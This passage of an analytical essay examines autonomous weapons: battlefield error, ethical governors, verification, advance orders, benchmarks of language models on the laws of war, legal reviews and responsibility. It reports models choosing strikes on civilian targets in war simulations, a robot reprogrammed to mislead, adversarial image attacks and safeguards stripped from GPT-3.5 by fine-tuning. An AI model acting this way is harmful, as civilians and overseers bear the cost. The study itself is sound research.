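Sharkey replies that soldiers' misconduct does not show that a machine would behave better, and that governments should spend the money on ethical training and supervision instead. The U.S. Army did some of this, revising the training of junior leaders to put more emphasis on battlefield ethics, according to its *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. After a US brigade in Iraq gave its soldiers such training in 2007 and 2008, the share who admitted needlessly damaging property fell from about 14 to 5 per cent,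 though some may only have learned which answer was expected. Still, soldiers' conduct can change, and an army that buys robots because its soldiers behave badly should first find out how much better they could behave.

Drawing on his own experience, Sassòli reaches the opposite conclusion. He saw many violations by people in the wars he visited, and he thinks it more reasonable to expect compliance from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire. He compares a robot's technical failures to those of cars, which cause far fewer accidents than driver error does. His argument is persuasive about rape, looting and revenge. But unlike most mistakes by frightened soldiers, an engineer's mistake is repeated in every copy of the weapon. And a government that wants its army to commit atrocities could use robots without the risk that they would refuse.

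Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, take the argument furthest and conclude that only ethically programmed weapons, and no human soldiers, should fight wars. They accept that the weapons of the time could not reliably tell fighters from civilians, but they set feasibility aside and expect the technology to improve. Their conclusion therefore depends on weapons being able to make this distinction, which is disputed.

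Human errors of perception are a better argument for autonomous weapons than atrocities are. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close to a pair of helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them by eye for Iraqi aircraft, and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people on board died. Arkin blames the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 partly on "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He argues that robots need not do this.

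Machines can make a similar mistake if their criteria for identifying targets are too broad, even if those criteria were written calmly. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew, who had about a minute, accepted the classification. British investigators found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.

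The best argument for the machine is Arkin's point that it need not shoot first to save itself. Sassòli adds that a robot can hold its fire until somebody or something has established that the target is lawful. In the town with 20 fighters, an army could choose the strict setting that misses eight of them, because it would lose equipment, not a soldier's life, if it missed a fighter. But it might not choose that setting. A drone with ten minutes of battery left cannot wait long, and a commander who needs those eight fighters dead has a reason to lower the threshold.

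### Evidence from recent wars

No military is known to have published an error rate for a weapon that decided by itself, in combat, which people were fighters. There has been little opportunity to measure one openly. Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. Their record there is weak evidence of how they would perform in a town. The figures that do exist come from cases in which a person chose or approved the target, so they don't measure how often a weapon makes mistakes when it decides alone.

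The best-known figures from Ukraine measure how often drones hit their targets, not how well they recognise them. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar wrote that software that steers a drone through its final approach can raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Her figures come from interviews in Ukraine, not a controlled trial. The operator picks the target and locks the drone onto it, and the software keeps following it if jamming cuts the link. Under the ICRC's definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. The software may save civilians from stray drones, but if the operator has picked a farmer's van, it makes the farmer more likely to be killed.

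The US Army has made a rare direct comparison between people and software. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These were the corps's own figures, not battlefield results. Software has improved a great deal since, so the gap may well have closed. The drop in snow matters more in the long run, because it shows that a system's average accuracy can badly mislead a commander about how well it will work in the conditions he faces.

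An attacker who has found the right person must still decide whether to attack him. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Israeli officers had used an AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. They ordered a strike in October 2023 that killed him. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, the strike also killed more than 125 civilians. The software had helped find Biari, but people had decided that the expected harm was acceptable.

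The closest thing to a field error rate for identifying people comes from a check of Lavender, an Israeli system that scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. If the sample was representative, as many as 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. The 90 per cent figure corresponds to the last column of the classifier table, so it already accounts for how rare fighters were. But the army did the check itself, and the check tested for links to a group, which do not always make someone a lawful target.

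Officers formally approved each target. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also told +972 that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the army had set a limit on civilian harm in advance, as Schmitt proposed for machines, but the limit was far higher than the very conservative one he said the law would require.

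## Later designs: narrower rules, prediction, proof and trained models

Arkin wanted his governor to judge a whole attack, including whether the civilian harm was proportionate. Sensors often cannot supply the facts needed for that judgment, and most later designers have given the machine less to judge. Some gave it only a few clear prohibitions, or had commanders write its limits in advance. Others tried to predict or prove what it would do. More recently, armed forces have begun trying out language models, whose behaviour comes mostly from training and not from rules a programmer wrote.

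### Only the clearest prohibitions

In *AI in Weapons*, the Australian defence researchers Scholz and Galliott propose "minimally just" AI. People choose the target in the usual way. While the weapon is on its way, its software checks for a short list of things, such as a red cross, a protected site or a signal of surrender. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, the weapon follows a failsafe instruction instead of its original order.

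Scholz and Galliott call Arkin's governor "maximally just" because it reasons about everything that is ethically permissible. The weapon they propose has far less to interpret. It can only cancel an attack that a person has ordered, not start one.

This makes its mistakes much less dangerous. If the software misses a red cross, the weapon hits what an ordinary bomb would have hit. If it detects a red cross where there is none, the army wastes a bomb and may lose a chance to protect its own troops. So even mediocre recognition software could save some lives, as long as commanders do not take more risks because they trust it.

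But the list is very short. Nobody in the bakery queue carries a protected symbol, so the weapon would not stop for them. Scholz and Galliott mention a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge just as a passenger train was passing, and suggest that a weapon with AI might have prevented this, but passenger trains are not on their list either. To abort that attack, the weapon would have had to recognise civilians in general, and somebody would have had to decide how many civilian deaths destroying the bridge could justify.

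An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition depot. The law forbids this, and Scholz and Galliott suggest checking new symbols with the Red Cross to expose fakes. Because the weapon reacts only to unexpected symbols, planners who know about a fake can list it as expected. This is sensible, but planners could also list a real hospital's symbol as expected and so remove its protection. The weapon's log would record this.

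Recognition software might also be fooled. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling wear on stop signs, and a recognition program read every one as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. When another group tested the same signs with a program that first finds the sign in the whole picture, the program identified all of them correctly. Scholz and Galliott want countries to share images and code so that many people can test them, though attackers could practise on them too. In a later journal version, Galliott and Scholz note that the items on the list vary in difficulty. A wounded soldier is harder to recognise than a red cross, which is designed to be easy to see.

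### Simulating the consequences first

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, gave his robots a "consequence engine", a simulator that tries out possible actions before the robot chooses one. Winfield, Blum and Liu described the first trials in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014).

They used small wheeled robots in an arena with an area marked as a hole. One robot played a person walking towards the hole without noticing it. Every half second, the other robot simulated about 30 possible next moves, each up to ten seconds ahead, and scored the results for itself and for the person. Safety scored 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it picked any move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it picked the move with the least bad result for the person, so it would risk a collision to prevent a fall.

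When one person was heading for the hole, the robot always saved them by driving into their path. Winfield's team then sent two people towards the hole at once, and the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. It often turned towards one, then towards the other, and ran out of time. The engine chose again every half second and kept no record of its previous choice, so a tiny change in position could reverse it.

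A programmer could make the robot stick to its decision, but it might then ignore a real change in the situation. Air defence poses a similar problem when two missiles arrive together. The rule was simple and undisputed, yet the robot failed to follow it in a case only slightly harder than the one it had handled successfully.

The simulator also has to predict what people will do. The stand-in for a person moved simply and predictably, unlike people in a battle. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) applies simulation to an autonomous weapon under rules of engagement, and proposes a way for the system to work out by itself how much weight to give each ethical attribute. But its example leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because it assumes that the weapon already recognises targets reliably and can produce a trustworthy score for proportionality.

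Winfield later showed how easily someone could misuse his invention. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), he and Dieter Vanderelst programmed a robot to help a player in a guessing game. The robot had the right answer, predicted when the player was about to choose wrongly, and intervened. Changing one line of code made it compete with or mislead the player instead. A robot needs the same ability to foresee harm whether it is meant to prevent harm or cause it.

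Minimally just AI has this weakness too, because software that finds red crosses so that a weapon can avoid them can also be used to attack them. Any army that installs such a layer therefore has to control who can change it, much as Arkin's design required two people to approve changes to the laws of war stored in the governor's memory.

### Proving that a machine follows its ranking

Testing can miss a fault like the one in Winfield's robot if nobody thinks of sending two people towards the hole. Formal verification checks every case at once. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied it to ethical decisions in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their main example was an unmanned civilian aircraft in an emergency.

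The aircraft's decision software stores beliefs, goals, plans and a list of ethical principles ranked by importance. It normally uses a plan that breaks none of the principles. If every remaining plan would break at least one, it compares the principles each would break and selects the plan with the least serious breach.

Suppose the ranking puts harm to people first, then harm to animals, then loss of the aircraft. The engine fails, and the aircraft can come down on a busy road, in a field of cattle or in an empty lake. It chooses the lake. In a simplified form, let *w*(*p*) be the seriousness of the worst breach that the software believes plan *p* involves. Dennis and colleagues then want to prove that whenever the software chooses *p*,

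*w*(*p*) ≤ *w*(*q*) for every available plan *q*.

A program called a model checker runs the decision software through every combination of beliefs the software could have and looks for one in which the property fails. If it finds none, the property is proved. This takes a lot of computing because each additional yes-or-no belief can double the number of combinations, so twenty can give about a million.

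The proof relies on the software's information, which may be wrong. If its data show an empty lake when there are swimmers in it, the aircraft kills them and the theorem still holds. The proof also assumes that somebody correctly recorded which principles each plan would break, and that the ranking is right. It applies only to the version of the software the researchers checked, so changing even one line, as Vanderelst and Winfield did, would require a new proof.

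A strict ranking also fits the laws of war badly, because proportionality requires trade-offs and a strict ranking excludes them. If avoiding harm to civilians comes first, the software would never attack the rocket truck while there was a queue outside the bakery, however many soldiers the rockets were about to kill. The law would sometimes allow that attack. Ranking it lower would be much worse, because any number of civilian deaths would then count for less than whatever ranked above them.

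Verification is therefore most useful for rules that are already precise. An engineer could use it to prove that a weapon's software never allows a fourth attack when the limit is three, even if two attack requests arrive at the same moment.

### Limits written before the mission

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from the problem of time. A missile-defense weapon acts too fast for anyone to follow. An underwater drone may cross an ocean so slowly that the person watching it stops paying attention. One person also can't watch every member of a swarm.

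Devitt proposes that before commanders send out an autonomous system, they write an "advance control directive" setting out what it may do. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use an advance care directive to record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. Commanders would first train with the system and watch it in simulation, which would slow down a fast system so that they could think through each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they could see a whole voyage. Investigators could later compare what the system did with what the commander had authorised.

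Devitt does not specify the legal limits or prohibitions that a directive should contain. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because patients accept the consequences for themselves, while a commander's directive decides what may happen to other people. Even in medicine, Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that directives often fail because people cannot predict what they will want in a situation they have never faced. Simulation is a good response to that problem if it includes the situations that later arise.

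The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, is a much more detailed plan for turning advance orders into checks. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, designed it for AI agents in general and included a section on defence. It works like this:

1. The armed forces register the weapon and record the officer accountable for it.
2. A planner writes the mission order in the usual format and pairs paragraphs of it with rules that software can check. The rules of engagement and the commander's intent become clauses in the same way.
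3. An officer approves the plan, which signs it cryptographically and attaches it to the weapon's entry in the register.
4. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock compares the act with the clauses. It allows the act, denies it or refers it to a named commander.
5. The system records each verdict and the version of the orders that applied.

A clause can also require separate approval from two or more officers for certain kinds of attack. In a physical machine, a chip can enforce the clauses, so the weapon stays within them even when it loses contact with its commander. Its authority to act ends at the plan's limits of area or time. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

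Blycha and colleagues have a more modest and realistic aim for the interlock than Arkin had for his governor, which was meant to decide whether an attack is lawful. They leave distinction and proportionality to the commander and a legal officer, so the interlock can allow an unlawful attack if the mission plan permits it.

They also have a good rule for software that learns. A component trained on an officer's past decisions may request another approval or narrow what the machine is allowed to do, but it can never widen the machine's authority. If the training goes wrong, the usual result is that the machine refuses too often.

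The system shares some of the governor's weaknesses. Blycha and colleagues warn that poor drafting "can cause more harm than it prevents". A drone that has lost its link follows the last orders it received, so a recall has no effect until the link returns. If two officers must approve an attack by radio, jamming will prevent the attack. The system also records approvals without preventing officers from giving them thoughtlessly, so it would have recorded an officer approving a target every 20 seconds but would not have stopped the approvals.

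Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm done by AI agents with and without the architecture, but no results are available yet.

### DARPA's attempt to score ethical performance

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV on how well such designs work. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, it aims to measure both the "ethical difficulty" of a task and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. The winners included Lockheed Martin and Kitware, a software company.

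Arkin is working with Lockheed Martin. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a readiness level made up of a number and optional letters. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 is the minimum that a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers show improvements on that. The letters stand for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm further. The paper's example is the scenario from Arkin's 2009 demonstration, in which a convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The paper describes how a weapon would be tested on many variations of this scenario, but reports no scores.

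The most informative results so far are in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). It very probably belongs to the programme, since DARPA funded it, several of the researchers are from Kitware, and it uses the same idea of readiness levels. The researchers divided five principles from the Pentagon's AI policy into 135 things that a simulator can measure, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. They then wrote a simple search program for a drone that had to find and mark targets such as a mobile radar, and tested it in 215 simulated settings.

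The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemies and other objects, and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

The drone's recognition was good, but its program did not make adequate use of what it recognised. Recognising things and using that information well are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. A rule against marking a target within a set distance of a civilian would probably have helped a great deal. Constraints like Arkin's are still needed when recognition improves, and they become more useful.

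A commander who looked only at the score, though, could prefer a drone that failed a test to one that passed them all. Suppose a drone takes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes them all, its score is the lowest of the three difficulties, 30, with a confidence of 100 per cent. If it fails only the easiest test, that test is dropped, so the score rises to 50 and the confidence falls to 67 per cent. Diller and colleagues use this method to track successes and failures separately.

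"Ethical difficulty" also covers less than the name suggests. In the vehicle-spotting example, it depends on the hour, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude, which make vehicles harder to see but don't make it harder to decide what is right. The experiments also varied how many civilians were present and how close they were, but a high score would still be weak evidence that a drone could weigh five lives against a rocket truck.

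### How principles get into a trained model

Language models learn from large amounts of text, and their developers then train them further to behave in certain ways. One method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices are used for further training. The principles influence the trained model's behaviour, but no line of code corresponds to any of them.

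A user can also put rules in a model's instructions. This is quick, and anybody can read the rules, but the model may misread or fail to follow them.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a way to improve written rules for robots. A language model generates a rule, generates a situation that tests it, and amends the rule to make it more general. This is a clever way to cover cases that rule-writers cannot foresee, though it covers only those a model can generate.

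Google DeepMind later tested whether models follow limits set for a particular robot's body, such as how much force it may use and how far it may reach. The benchmark is called ASIMOV but is unrelated to DARPA's project of the same name. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits at least 30 per cent of the time when it also had to reason about physics and images. Newer models may do much better, but ordinary control software can enforce a limit on force nearly every time, so there is little reason to rely on a language model for this.

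### Language models and the laws of war

The simplest test is to ask a model for help with a war crime. In 2025, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for violations of IHL, such as advice on attacking civilians or using banned weapons. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the results show that leading models can recognise and reject openly unlawful requests. Some models refused in a few words, while others cited the rules the request would break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explanatory refusals, at 80 per cent. The *Framework* calls the results encouraging but the ability brittle.

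Commanders are more likely to ask a model to plan an operation than to ask it directly for a war crime, so Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which actions models chose on their own. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, ranging from sending messages to bombing a refugee camp. The prompts described the countries and recent events and included an instruction to write out reasoning before choosing. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

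| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | Two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | One-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | One-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and the military, and may be lawful to attack. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average number of expected deaths for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that behaves well at the start of a conflict may behave worse later, and a test that asks single questions would not detect this.

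The figures look less extreme as a share of all choices. In each run, six countries chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, which makes 252 choices. A model choosing at random would have picked about 42 civilian targets per run, while even LLaMA picked one only about 1.4 per cent of the time. That rate would still be unacceptable in a military officer.

Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged aggression, since half of the options were strikes. He tested no human players, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. The models are also several generations old.

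*WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent for compliance with the laws of war, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31.0 per cent. This gap matters for weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link can only use a model it carries on board. Small models have been improving quickly, but large ones are likely to stay ahead.

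Claude refused only 8.1 per cent of the requests, and *WARBENCH* found no connection between how often a model refused and how well it followed the law. The commercial models available only online refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, which suggests a filter on the subject rather than a legal judgement.

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, which is unsurprising given how much the law on proportionality leaves open. Attacks on protected sites made up another 27 per cent, and the use of banned or restricted weapons 11 per cent. The rules on both are among the clearest in the laws of war, and a separate program with a good map and a list of weapons could have caught many of these violations.

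*ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes its 519 prompts from American rules: the Law of War, the Rules of Engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. It measures how often models answer correctly and how often they refuse. The ethics regulation is largely about things like gifts and conflicts of interest, so an overall score would partly reflect knowledge that has little to do with targeting. A model that can state a rule correctly may also still break it when planning an attack.

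These tests mostly concern models that advise people, and none of them put a language model in control of a real weapon. Drinkall lists American military projects that use language models for planning and intelligence, but such systems are not autonomous weapons under the usual definition.

### An outside check or trained-in values

An outside check is much easier to predict than a language model. Given the same drone position and boundary, it will give the same answer every time. A language model can give different answers to the same question, which is why Drinkall had to run each simulation repeatedly. Long conversations and unusual wording can also change its behavior. But the check is predictable only for a given set of inputs, and if a camera supplies them, the result is no more reliable than the camera's software.

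Trained models cover far more situations than hand-written rules. Suppose a soldier lays his rifle on the ground, points to a wounded friend and waves a drone away. No programmer is likely to have written a rule for this, but a good model could infer that he is probably not attacking. It could also detect a playground at a supposed barracks, which a rule-based check would miss unless someone had anticipated it. This broader coverage is the best reason to use trained models, and it has become a stronger reason as the models have improved.

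The check is easier to inspect because a lawyer can read a clause, object to it and see what changes when someone rewrites it. Arkin told Weng in 2017 that neural networks may give good results but cannot explain them afterwards. Today's models can give fluent explanations, but these don't always match what produced the answer. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings to some extent, but not well enough to determine its rules of engagement.

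Neither approach is safe from someone who wants to remove it. Vanderelst and Winfield needed to change only one line of code. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

An army could use both a trained model and fixed rules to look for reasons not to attack, with either able to stop the weapon and neither able to authorise an attack by itself. Suppose the model catches 92 of every 100 unlawful attacks and the fixed rules catch 60. If their mistakes were independent, about three would get through. In practice more would, because both would often depend on the same camera and the same intelligence. The combination would also block more lawful attacks than either alone.

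An armed force can write its own rules and have its lawyers approve them, whereas the values in a commercial model come mostly from the company that trained it, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic. An army could train its own model, but it would still have to test the model to find out what it had learned.

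## Legal review, testing and responsibility

Article 36 of Protocol I already requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies whether the weapon's limits come from written rules or from training. States must carry it out while studying, developing, buying or adopting the weapon, so it is one of the few rules of war that apply in peacetime.

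When governments negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, some wanted an international body to assess new weapons. The idea got little support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), so each state reviews its own weapons.

### Who reviews, and what they look for

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that states may choose their own procedure for the review. A standing committee, a single official, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser can do it. The review has to cover every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law. Buchan doubts that a commander could review a complex AI system, because the commander would have no engineers to consult and might not know enough law outside IHL.

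Reviewers consider how the army expects to use the weapon, not every way someone might misuse it. They first check whether a treaty specifically bans or restricts it, then turn to general rules such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances.

Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that reliably tells soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could tell commanders to use it only in the first set of conditions. An engineer could then build part of that advice into the vehicle by preventing the gun from firing above a set speed.

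The duty to conduct legal reviews covers more than autonomous weapons. Buchan thinks Israel's Lavender system needed a review because software that helps find targets directly affects an army's ability to attack. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review such software.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article cited by Buchan. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries that answered a questionnaire. One of them, the United States, is not a party to the protocol but conducts reviews as a matter of policy. Israel, also not a party, conducts them too. States usually keep their reviews secret, so more states may conduct them than is known, but secrecy also makes it hard to tell a serious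 review from a formality.

The elements that states adopted in September 2026 mention legal reviews but do not make them more uniform. Türkiye said that each state would conduct them "in accordance with its own obligations", according to the United Nations transcript. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, had argued that national reviews were not enough for autonomous weapons. It has a point, because a government that interprets a general rule by itself, in secret, has little reason to reject a weapon its generals want. Australia has tried to encourage more openness by hosting three expert meetings since 2023, the latest in Geneva in March 2025, where officials described how their countries review weapons.

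### Updates and learning

Software changes after its legal review far more than a rifle does. Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps altering the product. The supplier may also hold most of the test data, and contracts or trade secrets can keep reviewers from seeing it.

Buchan thinks an updated weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not be material, but changing software that defends a military network so that it can pursue attackers into their own networks would be. Australia's guidance goes further, extending reviews throughout an autonomous weapon's life.

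Many updates fall between Buchan's two examples. Suppose a supplier retrains a drone's recognition software on new pictures so that it works better in snow. The drone's function is the same, but it may now misidentify objects it used to recognize correctly. Nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing the drone again. Even on Buchan's narrower view, then, an army should retest after every such update, though its lawyers need not always write a new opinion.

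Weapons that keep learning in use are even harder to test. Lundgren and Wood think that armed forces almost certainly cannot test and verify them well enough to field them. That seems right if the learning has no limits. It is less clear that this is true of a weapon that learns only how far ahead of a moving tank to aim, while its list of targets and its minimum distance from civilians stay fixed. Reviewers would still have to consider everything it might learn before the next review. If 100 drones learned separately, the army would also soon have 100 slightly different weapons to test.

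### What counts as a failure

Testers need to know what counts as a breach. If a commander limits a weapon to three engagements in two hours, for example, testers can count the breaches in its log.

Violations of proportionality are harder to count, because lawyers can disagree about whether an attack was lawful. Suppose a weapon carries out 300 simulated attacks and military lawyers review them. They agree that 260 were lawful but disagree about the other 40. The weapon's violation rate could then be anything from zero to about 13 per cent, depending on which lawyers are right, and running more simulations would not resolve their disagreement.

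A treaty that required limits on area, time and engagements would therefore give testers defined limits to test against. Specific bans would also help reviewers. If a state accepted the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, its reviewers could reject an automatic sentry gun at the first step of the review. Today they have to predict how general rules would apply to the gun wherever the army expects to put it.

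Buchan argues that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, so a new treaty would also affect weapons already in service. Some states already consider likely changes in the law, and he says they do this to avoid paying for weapons they may soon be unable to use.

Testers need trials to measure how often a weapon mistakes a school bus for a rocket launcher, because they can't get that rate from a clean log or a formal proof that the software respects its limits.

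### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the weapon makes no such mistake in *n* independent trials. If its true rate of violations is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

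| Clean trials | Violation rate they support | Violations still possible in 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | Below 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | 1 |

A clean record can also be luck. A weapon that breaks the rules once in every 200 attacks would still complete 300 trials without a violation about 22 per cent of the time. A single violation in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

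The trials must also be independent. If testers build ten simulated villages and run the weapon 30 times in each, they have 300 results. But if its mistakes depend mostly on the village, they have in effect run only ten independent trials, and the bound is about 26 per cent.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose testers run Buchan's vehicle 270 times at low speed in good weather and 30 times at high speed in the rain, with no violations. The upper bound on the violation rate is below 1 per cent for all the trials combined, but about 10 per cent for the trials in the rain. Reviewers who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to restrict the vehicle to good weather.

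An army can run 30,000 trials cheaply in a simulator, but the results depend on how accurate the simulator is. The ICRC wanted states to keep the July 2026 draft's requirement to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments", which costs far more than simulation. SIPRI (2015) warned that reviewing autonomous weapons takes considerable money and technical skill, and urged states to cooperate. Cooperation would most help countries that buy a few drones and have no test range.

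Ordinary trials, however many, do not protect against an enemy who is looking for the weapon's mistakes. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that recognition software mistakes it for a military transport. A pattern that fools the weapon might never turn up in 30,000 random trials, but an enemy who found it could use it every day. Armies therefore also need testers who try to trick the weapon, and the 3/*n* rule does not apply to their results.

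### Sparrow's argument

Even a well-tested weapon will sometimes kill people it should not have. In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such deaths if the weapon was autonomous. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. In his view, armies may fight only if somebody can justly be held responsible for deaths like these, because otherwise they treat the enemy's lives as if they did not matter.

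Sparrow considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly, and they cannot control a machine designed to make its own choices. The commander sent the aircraft out, but his orders did not determine what it attacked. The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for anyone to control fully but are not responsible enough to blame.

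*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the commander did have control, because he could have left the weapon switched off. It adds that he knew the weapon would act by itself, so he could foresee that it might make mistakes. The encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* likewise suggests that the person who decided to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon, which cannot have a guilty mind.

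This reply is right that activating a weapon is a choice, but by the same reasoning a surgeon would be to blame whenever a patient died, since she can foresee that some will. We blame her only if she took an unreasonable risk. The commander's fault likewise depends on how large a risk he accepted and what he knew about it. If the weapon had completed 300 desert trials without a failure and then failed against tanks in the desert, he was probably not at fault, but he probably was if he had used it in a town.

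Devitt adds that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, or for decisions that others forced on them. A commander who never saw the test results may therefore be less to blame than the officials who withheld them.

### Commanders and states

Articles 86 and 87 of Protocol I, which Blycha and colleagues cite in the defence section of their design, require commanders to prevent and suppress violations by their subordinates. A commander can be guilty if he had information that should have warned him of a subordinate's crime and did not do what he could to stop it. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly because a drone cannot commit a crime. It applies to the superior of an officer who misuses a drone, but not obviously to an officer whose drone goes wrong.

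Prosecutors would do better to examine the commander's own decision to launch. Wilfully attacking civilians is a war crime under Protocol I, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness. An officer who kept using a drone after it had hit three ambulances might be convicted on that basis. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so convicting him there would be harder.

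States are easier to hold responsible than individuals because nobody has to prove a guilty mind. Under Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. But there must have been a violation. If a state's army tested its weapon properly, took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the state may owe the victims nothing.

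Governments sometimes compensate victims without admitting legal liability. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, though it never prosecuted anyone.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts", meaning they would have to pay for unlawful harm their autonomous weapons cause even if no person was at fault. This seems the best answer to the problem of honest mistakes. Victims would not have to find a culprit among dozens of programmers and officers, and armies would have a financial reason to test their weapons. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for each death, but the law does not guarantee that for ordinary weapons either. The greater difficulty is that victims can rarely sue a foreign state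 over its conduct in war, and the main military powers would be unlikely to accept a court that could hear such claims.

### What a record can settle

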